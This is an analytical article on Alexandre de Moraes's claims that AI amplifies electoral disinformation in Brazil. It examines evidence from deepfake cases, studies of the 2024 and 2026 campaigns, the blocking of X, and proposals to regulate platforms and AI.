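# Alexandre de Moraes on artificial intelligence as a threat to democracy

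## Who is Alexandre de Moraes, and why do the warnings carry weight?

Alexandre de Moraes is a Brazilian judge and law professor, born in São Paulo in 1968. He has served since March 2017 on the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's highest court. From August 2022 to June 2024 he also led the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections. In talks and interviews, he has warned that artificial intelligence makes electoral disinformation more powerful, and argued that candidates who use it to deceive voters should lose their candidacy or their office. Many public figures say something similar, but few have led the court that writes the campaign rules, ordered posts off the internet, and then voted on whether the constitution allowed it.

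### Two courts that share judges

The STF has eleven justices. Brazil's president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they may serve until they turn 75. They decide whether laws and official acts comply with the constitution, and nobody can appeal their rulings. The court also hears some criminal cases, including the one over the attempted coup that followed the 2022 election. Moraes was the rapporteur in that case, the justice who manages the proceedings and votes first.

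The TSE is smaller and its members rotate. It has seven judges: three from the STF, two from the Superior Court of Justice (the top court for federal law outside constitutional questions) and two practising lawyers, as Itabira Online explained when Moraes became TSE president. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. An STF justice who joins the TSE keeps the STF seat.

Brazil set up its electoral courts in 1932. Unlike in the United States, where state officials run elections, a single judicial institution in Brazil registers voters, counts the votes, certifies the winner and rules on disputes. The Brazilian Report's *Chief electoral justice puts AI on notice* (2026) describes this concentration of power as a way to keep partisans out and apply one standard nationwide. Three of the TSE's powers matter for the argument about AI.

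Before an election, the TSE issues resolutions that bind candidates, parties and platforms. One of these, Resolution 23.732/2024, bans deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people) from campaigns.

The TSE can also order posts removed, under what Brazilian lawyers call its "police power" over campaign propaganda. It extended this power furthest on 20 October 2022, ten days before a presidential runoff, when it adopted Resolution 23.714/2022 on a proposal from Moraes. *A utilização de redes sociais e serviços de mensageria privada pelo populismo* (Arraes and Silva, 2026), a study of the court's conduct that year, gives the details. The resolution prohibited anyone from spreading known falsehoods about the integrity of the vote. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour around election day, and faced fines of 100,000 to 150,000 reais for each hour after that.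 Once the court had found a post false, identical copies had to come down without a new lawsuit. In practice Moraes, as the court's president, could order that alone.

Augusto Aras, then Brazil's prosecutor general, asked the STF the next day to strike the resolution down, arguing that the TSE had usurped the power to legislate and introduced prior censorship. Justice Edson Fachin refused to suspend the rule, arguing that in a short campaign false news can fill the whole public space and crowd out the free exchange of ideas. In December 2023 the full STF upheld it with nine votes in favour and André Mendonça dissenting. Moraes voted with the majority while still president of the TSE. Such overlaps follow from how Brazil staffs the two courts, but they mean that the people who wrote an electoral rule can end up judging a challenge to it. Arraes and Silva conclude that the TSE's conduct in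 2022 was fundamental to the legitimacy of the election. Their evidence is rulings and legal literature, which is much more relevant to whether the court had the authority to act than to whether removing posts changed what voters believed.

Finally, the TSE can end a candidacy. *Cassação* cancels a candidate's registration or, after the vote, the mandate won, usually for abuse of power, corruption or fraud. The court can also bar a politician from running again, as it did to former president Jair Bolsonaro and his running mate Walter Braga Netto, for eight years, over abuse of economic power in the 2022 campaign. Its power extends to sitting presidents. In June 2017 it voted four to three against annulling the ticket that had won the 2014 presidential election.

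### When Moraes spoke for the electoral court

Moraes worked in law enforcement and politics before becoming a judge. He started as a public prosecutor, served as São Paulo state's secretary of justice (2002–2005) and of public security (2015–2016), and became federal justice minister under President Michel Temer in May 2016. Temer appointed him to the Supreme Federal Court (STF) the following year, after Justice Teori Zavascki died. He was a substitute judge at the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) from 2017 and a full member from 2020.

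| Period | President of the TSE | Moraes's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 – June 2024 | Alexandre de Moraes | STF justice and head of the TSE |
| June 2024 – May 2026 | Cármen Lúcia | STF justice; STF vice-president from September 2025 |
| Since 12 May 2026 | Kassio Nunes Marques | STF vice-president |

When Moraes talked about AI in early 2024, he was the official in charge of that year's municipal elections. In 2026 he had no seat on the electoral court.

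The concern continued after Moraes's presidency of the TSE. Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro appointed to the STF, told foreign ambassadors in 2026 that AI can serve to manipulate the popular will. "The problem is not that AI exists," he said, but that people can use it opaquely and fraudulently. His warning is some evidence that worry about AI in elections is not confined to one political camp.

There is more disagreement about who should act on the worry. In July 2026 Moraes, from the STF, took up a matter of AI involving Bolsonaro. Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026) reports that three members of the TSE regarded this as interference, because the subject concerned the October election and therefore belonged to the electoral court. Vilela (2026), in *Sequência de decisões transforma Moraes em "tribunal eleitoral paralelo"*, labeled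 the justice's series of decisions that month a "parallel electoral court". The TSE members' objection carries more weight than Vilela's, since they are colleagues who hold the powers at issue and need not disagree with Moraes about AI to object.

### The 2022 election and 8 January 2023

Moraes took over the TSE less than two months before the first round of a bitter presidential race between Bolsonaro, the incumbent, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Bolsonaro had already gathered foreign ambassadors to cast doubt on Brazil's electronic voting machines. On the day of the runoff, 30 October, the Federal Highway Police set up hundreds of roadblocks that kept voters in the Northeast from the polls. Moraes summoned the force's director and threatened him with prison unless the roadblocks came down. Lula won, and the TSE rejected a petition contesting the result.

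On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF building in Brasília. Moraes ordered arrests, had social media accounts shut down, and suspended the governor of the Federal District.

He has cited that day ever since as proof of what online disinformation can do. In a speech at the Lisbon Legal Forum on 28 June 2024, Moraes (2024) argued that before 8 January the big technology companies could perhaps say they did not know extremists were using their services, but that afterwards they could not, so regulation had to come at once. This is a fairly strong argument about what the companies knew, but it is weaker as evidence of what caused the attack. A sitting president also spread the falsehoods about voting machines, in person and on the record, and it is impossible to tell from the attack how much the networks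 added. Moraes also did not blame AI for the attack.

His conduct after the election made him one of the most disputed judges in the world. Supporters say he acted within the law and kept Brazil democratic. Critics accuse him of censorship and of acting as investigator and judge in the same cases. This criticism grew in August 2024, when he blocked the social network X nationwide. The United States imposed financial sanctions on him in July 2025 and lifted them that December. In September 2026, three of Brazil's leading newspapers, *O Estado de S. Paulo*, *O Globo* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, called for him to leave the STF after a Federal Police report described his close contacts with a former banker. The report did not identify him as formally under investigation for a crime. These disputes affect who will listen to his warnings about AI, though they have no bearing on whether he is right.

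### Digital extremist populism

Moraes's remarks on AI fit into a theory he developed for an older threat, which he calls "digital extremist populism". By this he means political groups that use social networks and their algorithms to manipulate voters and discredit the press and the courts. The conference paper *Digital populism and extremist digital populism* (2024) traces the term to the thesis with which he competed for a full professorship at the University of São Paulo, and to speeches he gave in 2024. The thesis became a book, Moraes (2025), *Democracia e redes sociais* ("Democracy and social networks"). The Lisbon speech is a short version of the same argument.

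He said there that the danger is as old as Aristotle's warnings about demagogues: some group exploits economic frustration to turn democracy into a caricature of itself. Two things are new. One is the social network, which he called "a true atomic bomb of communication". The other is constitutional review by judges, which the Allies required Germany, Italy and Japan to adopt in some form after the Second World War because Hitler and Mussolini had reached power through parliamentary rules. Courts with that power now stand in the way of would-be autocrats, who therefore treat them as the enemy. His examples were Hungary, Poland, the United States and Brazil.

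Moraes gave an economic explanation for why people listen to extremists. In his account, living standards improved for decades, then growth stalled while wealth became more concentrated. Much of the middle class blamed groups that had only recently gained access to schools and health care, when it might have blamed the economic model. Extremists aimed their messages at that resentment.

According to Moraes, the methods used to steer voters began in advertising. Someone searches once for a red car, Google keeps the information, and companies pay to show that person red cars. Political groups then adopted the method. They sorted people by what they looked up, such as abortion or guns, and sent them true items on the subject, followed by false ones, such as a claim that the rival party promotes abortion. Users feel free, but they rarely look past the first results, which someone else has put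 in order.

His most concrete example came from the TSE's own files. When a voter searched for candidate X, Google would first show pages about candidate Y, who had paid for the placement and declared the payment to the electoral court. Moraes called this a kind of electoral fraud, and the TSE stopped the practice. The case shows that a rival could pay to appear ahead of the information voters were looking for. But the buyers were ordinary candidates with declared budgets rather than extremists, and Moraes gave no figures on how many voters changed their minds. In the speech, he bases his claim that algorithms "capture" the voter's will on examples like these.

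The attack on institutions follows an order. The press comes first, because an influencer with 30 million followers and no expertise can pass for an equal of professional journalists only once the public distrusts them. Then come the courts, and here Moraes listed three methods:

- co-opting the judges;
- changing their number or retirement age, as Brazil's military regime did when it enlarged the STF from 11 to 16 and as Poland did more recently;
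- open confrontation, with insults and threats against judges and their families, which he said was the Brazilian case.

Moraes was himself a target of that confrontation, so he knows it first-hand. This also makes the theory awkward coming from him, because if attacks on judges are a symptom of the assault on democracy, it is hard to say what would count as legitimate criticism of a powerful judge.

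As Arraes and Silva summarise the book, such groups have separate cores for producing content, publishing it, financing it and giving it political cover, and they aim to break with democratic institutions. This describes the groups as a prosecutor would, with members and funders whom a court can identify and punish. Other scholars put more emphasis on the medium. Sial Neto, whom Arraes and Silva discuss, objects that "extremist" digital populism is not a distinct type, because digital populism always feeds on extremes. If Sial Neto is right, convicting the organisers would leave much of the problem in place. In the book, Moraes does limit the role of judges, saying that electoral courts should intervene only exceptionally, but effectively when they do.

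AI has little place in this theory. The titles of the book's four chapters and their sections cover disinformation law, freedom of expression, social networks, private messaging and the electoral courts, and none mentions AI. The annex does reprint the TSE's rules for the 2024 elections, including the deepfake ban. Moraes mentioned AI once in the Lisbon speech, and favourably, saying companies had told him that it let them remove 93% of child sexual abuse material before anyone had "liked" it. A year later, in an interview with *The New Yorker* that Rede Onda Digital reported on, he still described the threat in terms of networks and algorithms. His theory concerns who can reach which voters and with what content, and fabricated video and audio are one more kind of content.

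### Main statements, 2024–2026

- Late February 2024, University of São Paulo law school, to new students, as president of the TSE: AI can alter a speaker's words and lip movements, and millions see the result before the speaker can disprove it. Source: Faculdade de Direito da USP's *Temos de ficar alertas e fortalecer a democracia* (2024).
- 28 June 2024, Lisbon Legal Forum, to judges, politicians and academics: the speech on digital extremist populism described above.
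- June 2025, STF, Brasília, to fellow justices: a vote to hold platforms liable for users' unlawful posts, on platforms and not specifically on AI. Source: Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025).
- 1–3 June 2026, Lisbon Forum, in a talk on populism and polarisation: a citation of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and human dignity. Source: Correio Braziliense's *O Papa e a IA* (2026).
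- 11 June 2026, STF, Brasília, to fellow justices: the encyclical again, with the claim that platforms are not neutral and that networks act as a "steroid" for disinformation. Source: Abrão (2026), *Moraes cita encíclica do Papa Leão XIV para defender regulação das redes*.
- 21 August 2026 (date of the press reports), during the election campaign: AI is a steroid for electoral disinformation, and *cassação* is the remedy left for its misuse. Sources: Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes diz que IA é anabolizante para desinformação eleitoral* (2026) and O Tempo's *Candidatos que utilizarem IA para desinformação nas eleições poderão sofrer cassação* (2026).

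## What does Moraes say AI does to elections, and does the evidence agree?

Moraes described the harm in detail on 21 August 2026, six weeks before Brazil's general election, at an event in the University of São Paulo's law school. He calls AI an *anabolizante*, or steroid, for disinformation. The term fits the theory of digital extremist populism because a steroid enlarges muscle that already exists, in this case the social networks.

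Moraes argues that AI makes fakes cheaper to produce and more convincing, that a fake released late enough can't be corrected before the vote, and that a voter who believes it has lost some freedom to choose. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

### From the fake to the voter

Moraes said that since the 2022 election, AI has increased the capacity to produce false content and made manipulation more sophisticated. According to a Folhapress story on the news site MidiaNews, he described videos and audio altered to change a person's face, voice and even lip movements, so that the person seems to say something they never said.

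The part about cost is hard to dispute. Fontes (2026), in *Brazil's Democracy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes as a judge in Brazil's electoral justice system that almost anyone can now make such material in seconds, with features built into search engines, social networks and phone apps. Whether the results convince people is a separate matter. Cheapness might even work against it, since voters who meet many fakes may start to doubt recordings in general. (That would be bad in a different way, because a candidate caught on a genuine recording could then call it fake.)

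Moraes was most worried about the eve of the vote and election day itself. He said it is no use for people to admit a week later that something was false: "The election is over." An ordinary last-minute lie can also go uncorrected until after the vote, but AI can make the lie look like a recording of the candidate, which gives voters less reason to wait for confirmation.

The electoral rules already reflect this reasoning. In a bulletin from the TSE (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli described a "technological silence" from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, during which nobody may release content that AI has produced or modified. As he described it, the ban applies whether or not the content is false, so judges don't have to establish whether a video is true the night before the vote. The ban will do less to stop people who post from anonymous accounts they expect to abandon by the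 day after the vote.

Finally, Moraes said the challenge in 2026 would be to ensure that people who change their vote do so by their own decision, not because of invented content that someone presented as true. Correio do Povo's *Moraes diz que IA "anabolizou" desinformação e indica cassação por mau uso* quotes him as saying, "Disinformation attacks the voter's freedom of choice."

This claim is about individual voters. Someone who abandons a candidate over words the candidate never spoke has been harmed even if the election result stays the same. But campaigns are full of misleading persuasion, so Moraes needs a reason to treat a deepfake as worse than a slanted advertisement. The best reason is probably that voters can check an exaggeration against what the candidate really said, whereas a fabricated recording replaces the real statement. Moraes also made the larger claim that the practice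 is an attack on democracy.

In Moraes's account, people cause the harm at every step, and AI is their tool. Researchers on AI risk call this misuse and distinguish it from loss of control, in which an AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Moraes did not raise loss of control in the reported parts of the August talk, in his 2024 Lisbon speech or in his reported remarks on cloned voices that year. Justice Cármen Lúcia, who spoke at the same August event, also held people responsible. She said that technologies are human inventions meant to serve human beings, and that the problem starts when platform owners use them to exploit how people behave.

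### Cloned voices, including Moraes's own

By mid-May 2024, while he still led the TSE, Moraes had given the example of someone altering a person's voice to produce a speech the person never gave, which the big technology companies' networks then spread everywhere. "Not even your mother will believe that it wasn't you who said it," he said, according to Curto News, whose English text is partly machine-made and may not match his exact words. He added that the victim cannot reverse the loss, and used the example to argue for a law.

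Normally, a person who accuses a politician of saying something outrageous has to produce evidence. In this example, the cloned voice looks like that evidence, so the burden of proof shifts to the politician, who has to show before people vote that they never said it.

In December 2025, an audio clip was circulating in which a voice like Moraes's attacked the "coup-mongering vocabulary of evangelicals" and promised to ban religious phrases such as "lord of lords". Comprova, a fact-checking coalition of Brazilian newsrooms, concluded that someone had made it with AI. According to O Popular, the checkers searched for news reports of Moraes saying such things and found none. Pedro Burgos, an AI consultant, then pointed out that the voice did not always mark the ends of its sentences, a common fault in models that generate audio.

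Neither finding is proof by itself. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence in Moraes's case because journalists follow him closely, but it would mean little for a town council candidate no reporter covers. The fault in the audio will also disappear as the models improve. The checkers also had ten months before the next election. The case supports Moraes's point about how easily someone can fake a voice, and it suggests that his example is most worrying for people much less famous than he is.

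### The Argentine video

Moraes also cited an incident in Argentina in the August speech. OECD's *Brazilian Supreme Court Warns of AI-Driven Election Disinformation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions the incident but does not identify it. The most likely candidate is a fake video of former president Mauricio Macri from May 2025, because it closely matches the argument about the eve of the vote, but other cases are possible. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado (2025) documented two fakes from before Argentina's legislative elections that October. One showed Macri endorsing another party, and the other showed Jorge Taiana, a candidate for national deputy, announcing his withdrawal.

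The May video appeared on X the night before Buenos Aires city elected its legislature. It showed a fabricated Macri announcing that his party, PRO, was withdrawing its candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and supporting Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. A second video showed a fabricated Lospennato saying much the same. Libertarian accounts spread the Macri clip, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025).

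PRO's lawyers complained to the city's electoral court at 22:57 that night. The court ordered X to delete the posts the lawyers had identified (Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales*, 2025). On election day, Macri denounced the video as "an attempt at electoral fraud", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*.

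The video illustrates Moraes's point about timing almost perfectly but is a poor example of realism, since Macri himself called it crude and the Buenos Aires Times described it as low-quality. It may not have needed to be realistic, because a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn works if some supporters believe it for a single morning, and they may not think to check a former president's lip movements.

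The case also shows that a correction can arrive before voting ends, as Macri's did. He had a large following and the attention of the national press. It is unknown how many people saw the clip but missed his denial. Adorni's list came first and Lospennato's third, but that result would be possible whether the video moved thousands of votes or none.

Others have also treated this as an injury to freedom, as Moraes does. An opinion from Argentina's Ministerio Público Fiscal (2025) records the argument that deepfakes harm the right to choose freely, using the videos of Macri and Lospennato as the example.

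### How common were AI fakes in Brazil?

Ana Claudia Santano, who coordinates the election observation group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, published a small study of AI in the 2024 municipal elections, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*. Santano expected to find AI used mostly for jokes and satire, and wanted to know whether the TSE's new rules fitted what campaigns were doing.

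The group's observers watched short videos on TikTok from 4 September to 28 October 2024. They searched for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "elections", followed 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media channels, and worked with a partner project that was also tracking AI. They ran the suspicious videos through TrueMedia, a free detection tool. Most of the 20 items in the final sample were humorous or satirical, and Santano judged that none had an impact broad enough to affect a race.

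Twenty is very few for nearly eight weeks of campaigning in a country of Brazil's size, and it is the best evidence against the idea that deepfakes flooded the 2024 election. It is still weak evidence, for several reasons:

- The study covered one platform. Meta had just closed CrowdTangle, the tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and private messages were out of reach too.
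- Santano had no way to collect AI-made videos automatically, so somebody had to notice them first. A convincing fake is exactly the kind that observers would miss.
- The study does not say how many videos the accounts posted, so nobody can turn the 20 into a rate.
- Municipal races are local and small, which Santano herself offers as a possible reason for the lack of broad impact.

Santano also concludes that the results confirm the initial effectiveness of the TSE's rules, which seems too strong. The deepfake ban was in force throughout, and without a comparison it is impossible to tell whether it deterred candidates or few of them wanted to make deepfakes anyway.

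Some of the satire caused a kind of harm that Moraes's argument leaves out. Several videos invented a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, rivals for mayor of São Paulo. Santano notes that such material could amount to the crime of political violence against women even if it is irrelevant to the electoral contest.

The volume seems to have grown quickly afterwards. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) covers a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa, which reported an increase of 308%, or roughly a fourfold rise. This is striking because 2024 had an election and 2025 did not. But the total could still be small if it started low, and fact-checkers tend to pick what already looks suspicious or popular. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a second Lupa survey, of 1,294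 fact-checks in at least ten languages, which has the same selection problem. We therefore can't use such collections to estimate what share of the things people watch is fake, though they can show what kinds of fakes exist.

The evidence so far on the October 2026 election is journalism rather than a systematic count, but it suggests a change from 2024. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, found videos with 7.4 million views in which AI-generated "voters" said whom they would choose for president. TikTok had removed them by early September, according to la diaria's *Brasil* (2026). Two days after the first round, Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reported that the most frequent use of AI in the campaign had been deepfakes that invented endorsements of a candidate, also with millions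 of views. In late October, while Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, were still campaigning against each other, El Día's *La inteligencia artificial invade la campaña en Brasil y genera alertas* (2026) listed fake videos, made-up polls and candidates drawn as superheroes.

So Moraes was probably right in August 2026 that the problem had grown since 2022. But these reports focus on the most visible cases, and the 7.4 million views are not a count of voters, since one person can watch many times and some viewers may live abroad or be too young to vote.

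### Did the fakes deceive people?

Much AI content in campaigns deceives nobody. An AI image of a candidate in a superhero costume, for example, is no more deceptive than a drawing. In Argentina, according to La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas*, one fake video of Macri was labelled as an AI-made meme.

The hardest Brazilian case is a video in which an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro told his party's convention in July 2026 that "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro president". According to Correio Braziliense (2026), Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a "technological puppet", said it carried visible watermarks, and compared it to the paper figures and masks that campaigns have always used. Moraes saw a possible breach of a court order. According to Santos (2026), in *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake*, the TSE was then asked whether the law bans such a video even when it misleads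 no one.

If the lawyers' description is accurate, the third step of Moraes's argument barely applies here, because viewers who know they are watching a puppet can still make up their own minds. There may be other grounds for banning it, such as its use of a famous face to gain authority, but those are different from the harm to free choice that Moraes described at the law school.

Unlike a cloned voice, the AI-made voters imitate no real person, so there is no victim to come forward and deny the words. They can, however, create the false impression that ordinary people are moving towards a candidate. Moraes's example of the cloned voice doesn't cover this, although the TSE's deepfake ban does include synthetic images of fictitious people. It is unknown how many viewers thought the voters were real.

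View and share counts cannot fill that gap. Fontes cites research on false headlines which found that a headline's truth strongly affects how accurate people think it is but has little effect on whether they intend to share it. People also share things for fun or to annoy someone. A fake with a million shares may therefore have far fewer than a million believers, and share counts may underestimate belief in a fake that spreads quietly among trusting relatives.

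### Did they change votes?

No study has measured the effect of AI fakes on votes in Brazil's 2024 or 2026 elections. Researchers would have to know who saw a particular fake, who believed it, and how those people would otherwise have voted. The last is the hardest to determine, because a candidate's supporters are also the people most likely to see and believe a video that flatters that candidate.

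A sceptic can make a decent case that the alarm is overstated. The one study of 2024 found mostly jokes. Bolsonaro cast doubt on the voting machines in person in 2022, without a deepfake. And a fake that only confirms what its audience already thinks will not change many votes, however realistic it is.

The free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026) takes a milder view. Its report on Latin American elections lists more realistic fakes among the main challenges, but also says AI makes political communication cheaper, gives a voice to groups that campaigns used to exclude, and helps citizens monitor elections. Santano also advises against stigmatising the tools and prefers teaching people to recognise manipulation.

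The reply is that averages are the wrong thing to look at. Lula won the 2022 runoff by about 1.8 percentage points, so a switch of 0.9% of voters from Lula to his opponent would have erased the lead. To use invented figures, if a fifth of voters saw a fake on the last night, 30% of those believed it, and 15% of the believers switched sides, then 0.9% of voters would have switched (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15). The 15% is probably too high for a polarised presidential race, where most people have decided long before, but it might not be for a mayoral race between two little-known candidates.

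Despite her own results, Santano warns that synthetic content can upset the balance of a contest within hours. Her 20 videos do not count against this claim, because a year of harmless satire is little evidence about a single fake saved for the last night of a campaign. But the claim is also very hard to disprove, because every election without such a fake is consistent with it. It works better as a reason for precaution than as a description of what AI has done to Brazilian elections so far, and precaution has drawbacks. Artigo 19 lists the growth of punitive responses among the dangers that AI has brought to the region's elections, and Fontes, from inside the electoral courts, reports that the courts' interventions have already made the public worry about censorship.

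## Why does Moraes call the digital space a "no man's land", and what law would change it?

Moraes's proposals deal mostly with the platforms that spread fakes, and much less with the AI tools that make them. This fits his view of AI as a steroid for social networks. His best-known complaint about digital law, that people treat the networks as *terra de ninguém* ("no man's land"), comes from disputes that had almost nothing to do with AI.

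### Two phrases about social networks

Moraes used the phrase on 28 March 2023, at an STF hearing on whether platforms should be liable for what their users post. Pontes, reporting for Agência Brasil, quotes him as saying that people could not keep thinking of the networks as no man's land, free of all liability. He called the existing model bankrupt and said the attacks of 8 January resulted from its failure. "No man's land" is a common idiom in Portuguese, and Moraes also uses another, *terra sem lei* ("lawless land").

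Taken literally, the claim was false. Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, already made a platform liable if it disobeyed a court order to take a post down. What the article left open was the time before the order, when a post could spread and earn money while the company owed its victim nothing. A deepfake released the night before a vote might do all its damage in that time. (The gap was narrower in elections than elsewhere, because since October 2022 the TSE had been able to demand removal within an hour or two.)

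Moraes used the phrase as a warning in April 2024, after Elon Musk, the owner of X, accused him of censorship and said that X would stop complying with the court's orders. Late on 7 April, according to AP (2024), Moraes made Musk a target of an existing investigation and opened another into alleged obstruction. Global Voices' *On X, Elon Musk pushes a campaign against a Brazilian Supreme Court* reproduces part of the order, in which Moraes wrote in capital letters that social networks are neither lawless land nor no man's land.

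He responded in the same way on 8 January 2025, the day after Mark Zuckerberg announced looser moderation on Meta's platforms. Costa (2025), in *Justice Moraes says platforms may remain in Brazil if they respect law*, quotes him as saying that social networks could operate in Brazil only if they respected Brazilian law, "regardless of the bravado of irresponsible big tech leaders".

At the 2023 hearing, Moraes complained that the law failed to reach the platforms, which is hard to reconcile with his warning to Musk and Zuckerberg that it already applied to them. If it does apply, the courts only need companies to obey it. If there is a gap, in a democracy the legislature would normally fill it.

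### The blocking of X

On 7 August 2024 Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of delay. X did not comply. On 17 August it announced that it was closing its Brazilian operation, blaming what it called censorship orders and a threat to arrest its representative. Moraes then gave X 24 hours to name a new representative.

On 30 August he suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed the orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. Anyone who used a VPN or similar tool to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. He also told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction the same day. The suspension ended on 8 October, according to Citino (2024) in *Libertà di espressione o "libertà di aggressione"?*.

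Moraes (2024) based the order on disobedience, but he also invoked the municipal elections that October. He wrote that X was placing itself outside the law, as if social networks were no man's land, and that this put the elections at grave risk. A few paragraphs later, he warned that extremists could use AI to steer voters in secret, and that it would be dangerous if courts had no control over this. He supported the point by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement that superintelligence is a threat worth taking seriously.

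Moraes mentions AI alongside the "lawless land", but in each of these statements he uses that phrase for social networks. Bostrom is an odd authority to cite here, because his book is about machines that far surpass human intelligence and may escape human control, whereas the order is about people misusing ordinary software on a platform that ignores judges.

The suspension was in tension with Moraes's own theory, because blocking a whole network removes true information along with the false. It affected more than 20 million users, according to The Portugal Post's *Brazilian Judge Calls for Social Media Regulation at Lisbon Forum* (2026), and the first round of the municipal elections took place during it. Two months earlier, Moraes had told the Lisbon forum that voters should be bombarded with information, as long as it is true.

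### The law Moraes asked for in Lisbon

Moraes gave his fullest account of the remedy in that speech, on 28 June 2024. He said that if it were up to him, the law would have a single article, stating that what is forbidden in the real world is forbidden in the virtual one (Moraes, 2024). Judges would apply it, he said, and that would solve the problem. He admitted that the wording was not very technical and offered a more careful version, in which anyone responsible for something offline is responsible for it online.

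He also wanted companies to disclose how their algorithms rank content. If someone searches for a judge's name and sees only criticism, they currently can't tell whether the criticism is popular or the search company dislikes the judge. The single article wouldn't require this disclosure, because no offline rule makes a newsagent explain how the magazines are arranged, so Congress would have to write a separate rule.

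Moraes explained the third part, liability, by comparing a platform to a landlord who rents out a warehouse where the tenant sets up a cocaine laboratory. The landlord is not responsible while he knows nothing about it, but he becomes responsible if he finds out and, the next month, amends the contract to charge 10% more. Moraes argued that a platform that earns money from hate speech and directs its algorithms to spread it faster likewise can't call itself a mere warehouse for other people's information.

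The analogy works well for profit, though it understates the platforms' role, because they direct users to illegal posts and a landlord does not usually send customers to the laboratory. It works less well for knowledge, because the landlord has found a particular laboratory that everyone agrees is illegal. A platform knows that some of its millions of posts are illegal, but often not which ones, and people disagree about many of them. The analogy therefore supports liability after somebody has pointed out a clearly illegal post, but gives much less support to a duty to find such posts in advance.

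Moraes calls his proposal "minimalist regulation". He said in Lisbon that nobody wants to tell the platforms what they may publish or to define which news is true. Around May 2024, according to Curto News, he said the law should set basic standards for social networks without trying to "specify everything".

A short law could still be strict, because "what is forbidden offline" includes defamation, racism and incitement against the democratic order. Judges would have more discretion over which posts qualify if Congress left out the details. People who trust the courts may be happy with that, but those who object to Moraes's power see it as the proposal's main defect.

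### Can a filter for child abuse images catch anti-democratic posts?

Moraes argued that platforms could do more, citing their own account that AI removed 93% of child sexual abuse material before anyone "liked" it. They told him at a meeting that they sent the doubtful remainder to human reviewers within two hours. He asked whether they could do the same with Nazi, racist, misogynist and anti-democratic messages. They said they could if someone set objective criteria. Moraes thought this was easy. He said everyone knows what Nazism is, "even a Nazi", and the companies could use the law's definitions of anti-democratic acts.

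The inference is weak. Platforms find much of the child abuse material by comparing uploads with images that investigators have already identified, and those images are illegal regardless of who posts them or how they are captioned. The meaning of other content can depend on context. A swastika may appear in a recruitment video, a history lesson or a news report, and "The army should act" may be a call for a coup or a comment on flood relief.

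Even a small error rate matters at this scale. Suppose a network receives ten million posts a day and one in a thousand is an illegal call for a coup. A filter that catches 93% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the other posts would take down 9,300 illegal posts and 99,900 lawful ones. Human reviewers could restore many of the lawful posts, but they would have to check over 100,000 posts a day.

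AI has become much better at reading context since 2024, so the error rate could now be far lower. But better models can't resolve vagueness in the law. It is also unclear what the 93% is a percentage of. If the companies counted only the material they eventually found, the figure excludes whatever they missed.

A lawyer for Google had made a similar objection at the 2023 hearing. Pontes reports that the lawyer argued liability would lead to a general duty to monitor everything people post, and that borderline cases need a judge. The lawyer also said YouTube had removed more than a million videos in Brazil in 2022 without any new law. That figure is evidence of effort, but it is hard to judge how well the removals worked without knowing how many videos broke the rules.

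Moraes is more persuasive when he describes asking the companies why they didn't already filter such posts. Several replied that they would do so only if every company did. By his account, only hatred and cute animals make money on social networks, so a company that removed hatred on its own would lose users to its rivals. If he is right, a law binding all the companies would solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. Google and Meta have publicly said the opposite, that harmful content drives advertisers away. Both accounts come from interested parties, and Moraes's rests on his own retelling of private conversations.

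### Two bills that Congress has not passed

Moraes has repeatedly said that Congress should act. The obvious candidate was Bill 2630/2020, known in Brazil as the Fake News Bill, which would set duties for platforms. The Senate passed it in 2020, and it gained momentum after 8 January 2023. Its rapporteur, the deputy Orlando Silva, used the March 2023 hearing to ask for a quick decision, but the bill stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Moraes was probably referring to this bill when he said in 2024 that "we lost the opportunity to regulate this issue recently".

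In the same remarks he said that Brazil also had to "move forward in regulating artificial intelligence", and used the cloned voice as his example. He did not name Bill 2338/2023, the proposed general law on AI, in the reported remarks or in the 2024 Lisbon speech. Correio Braziliense (2026) described AI regulation as a cause that he and his colleague Gilmar Mendes championed at the 2026 Lisbon forum, but supporting regulation in general is not the same as endorsing a particular bill.

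The version of the AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would require AI systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier, so that people can check where the content came from. This would help with material from mainstream tools, but it would do less against the kind of campaign operative Moraes worries about, who removes the identifier or uses software from someone who ignores the rule.

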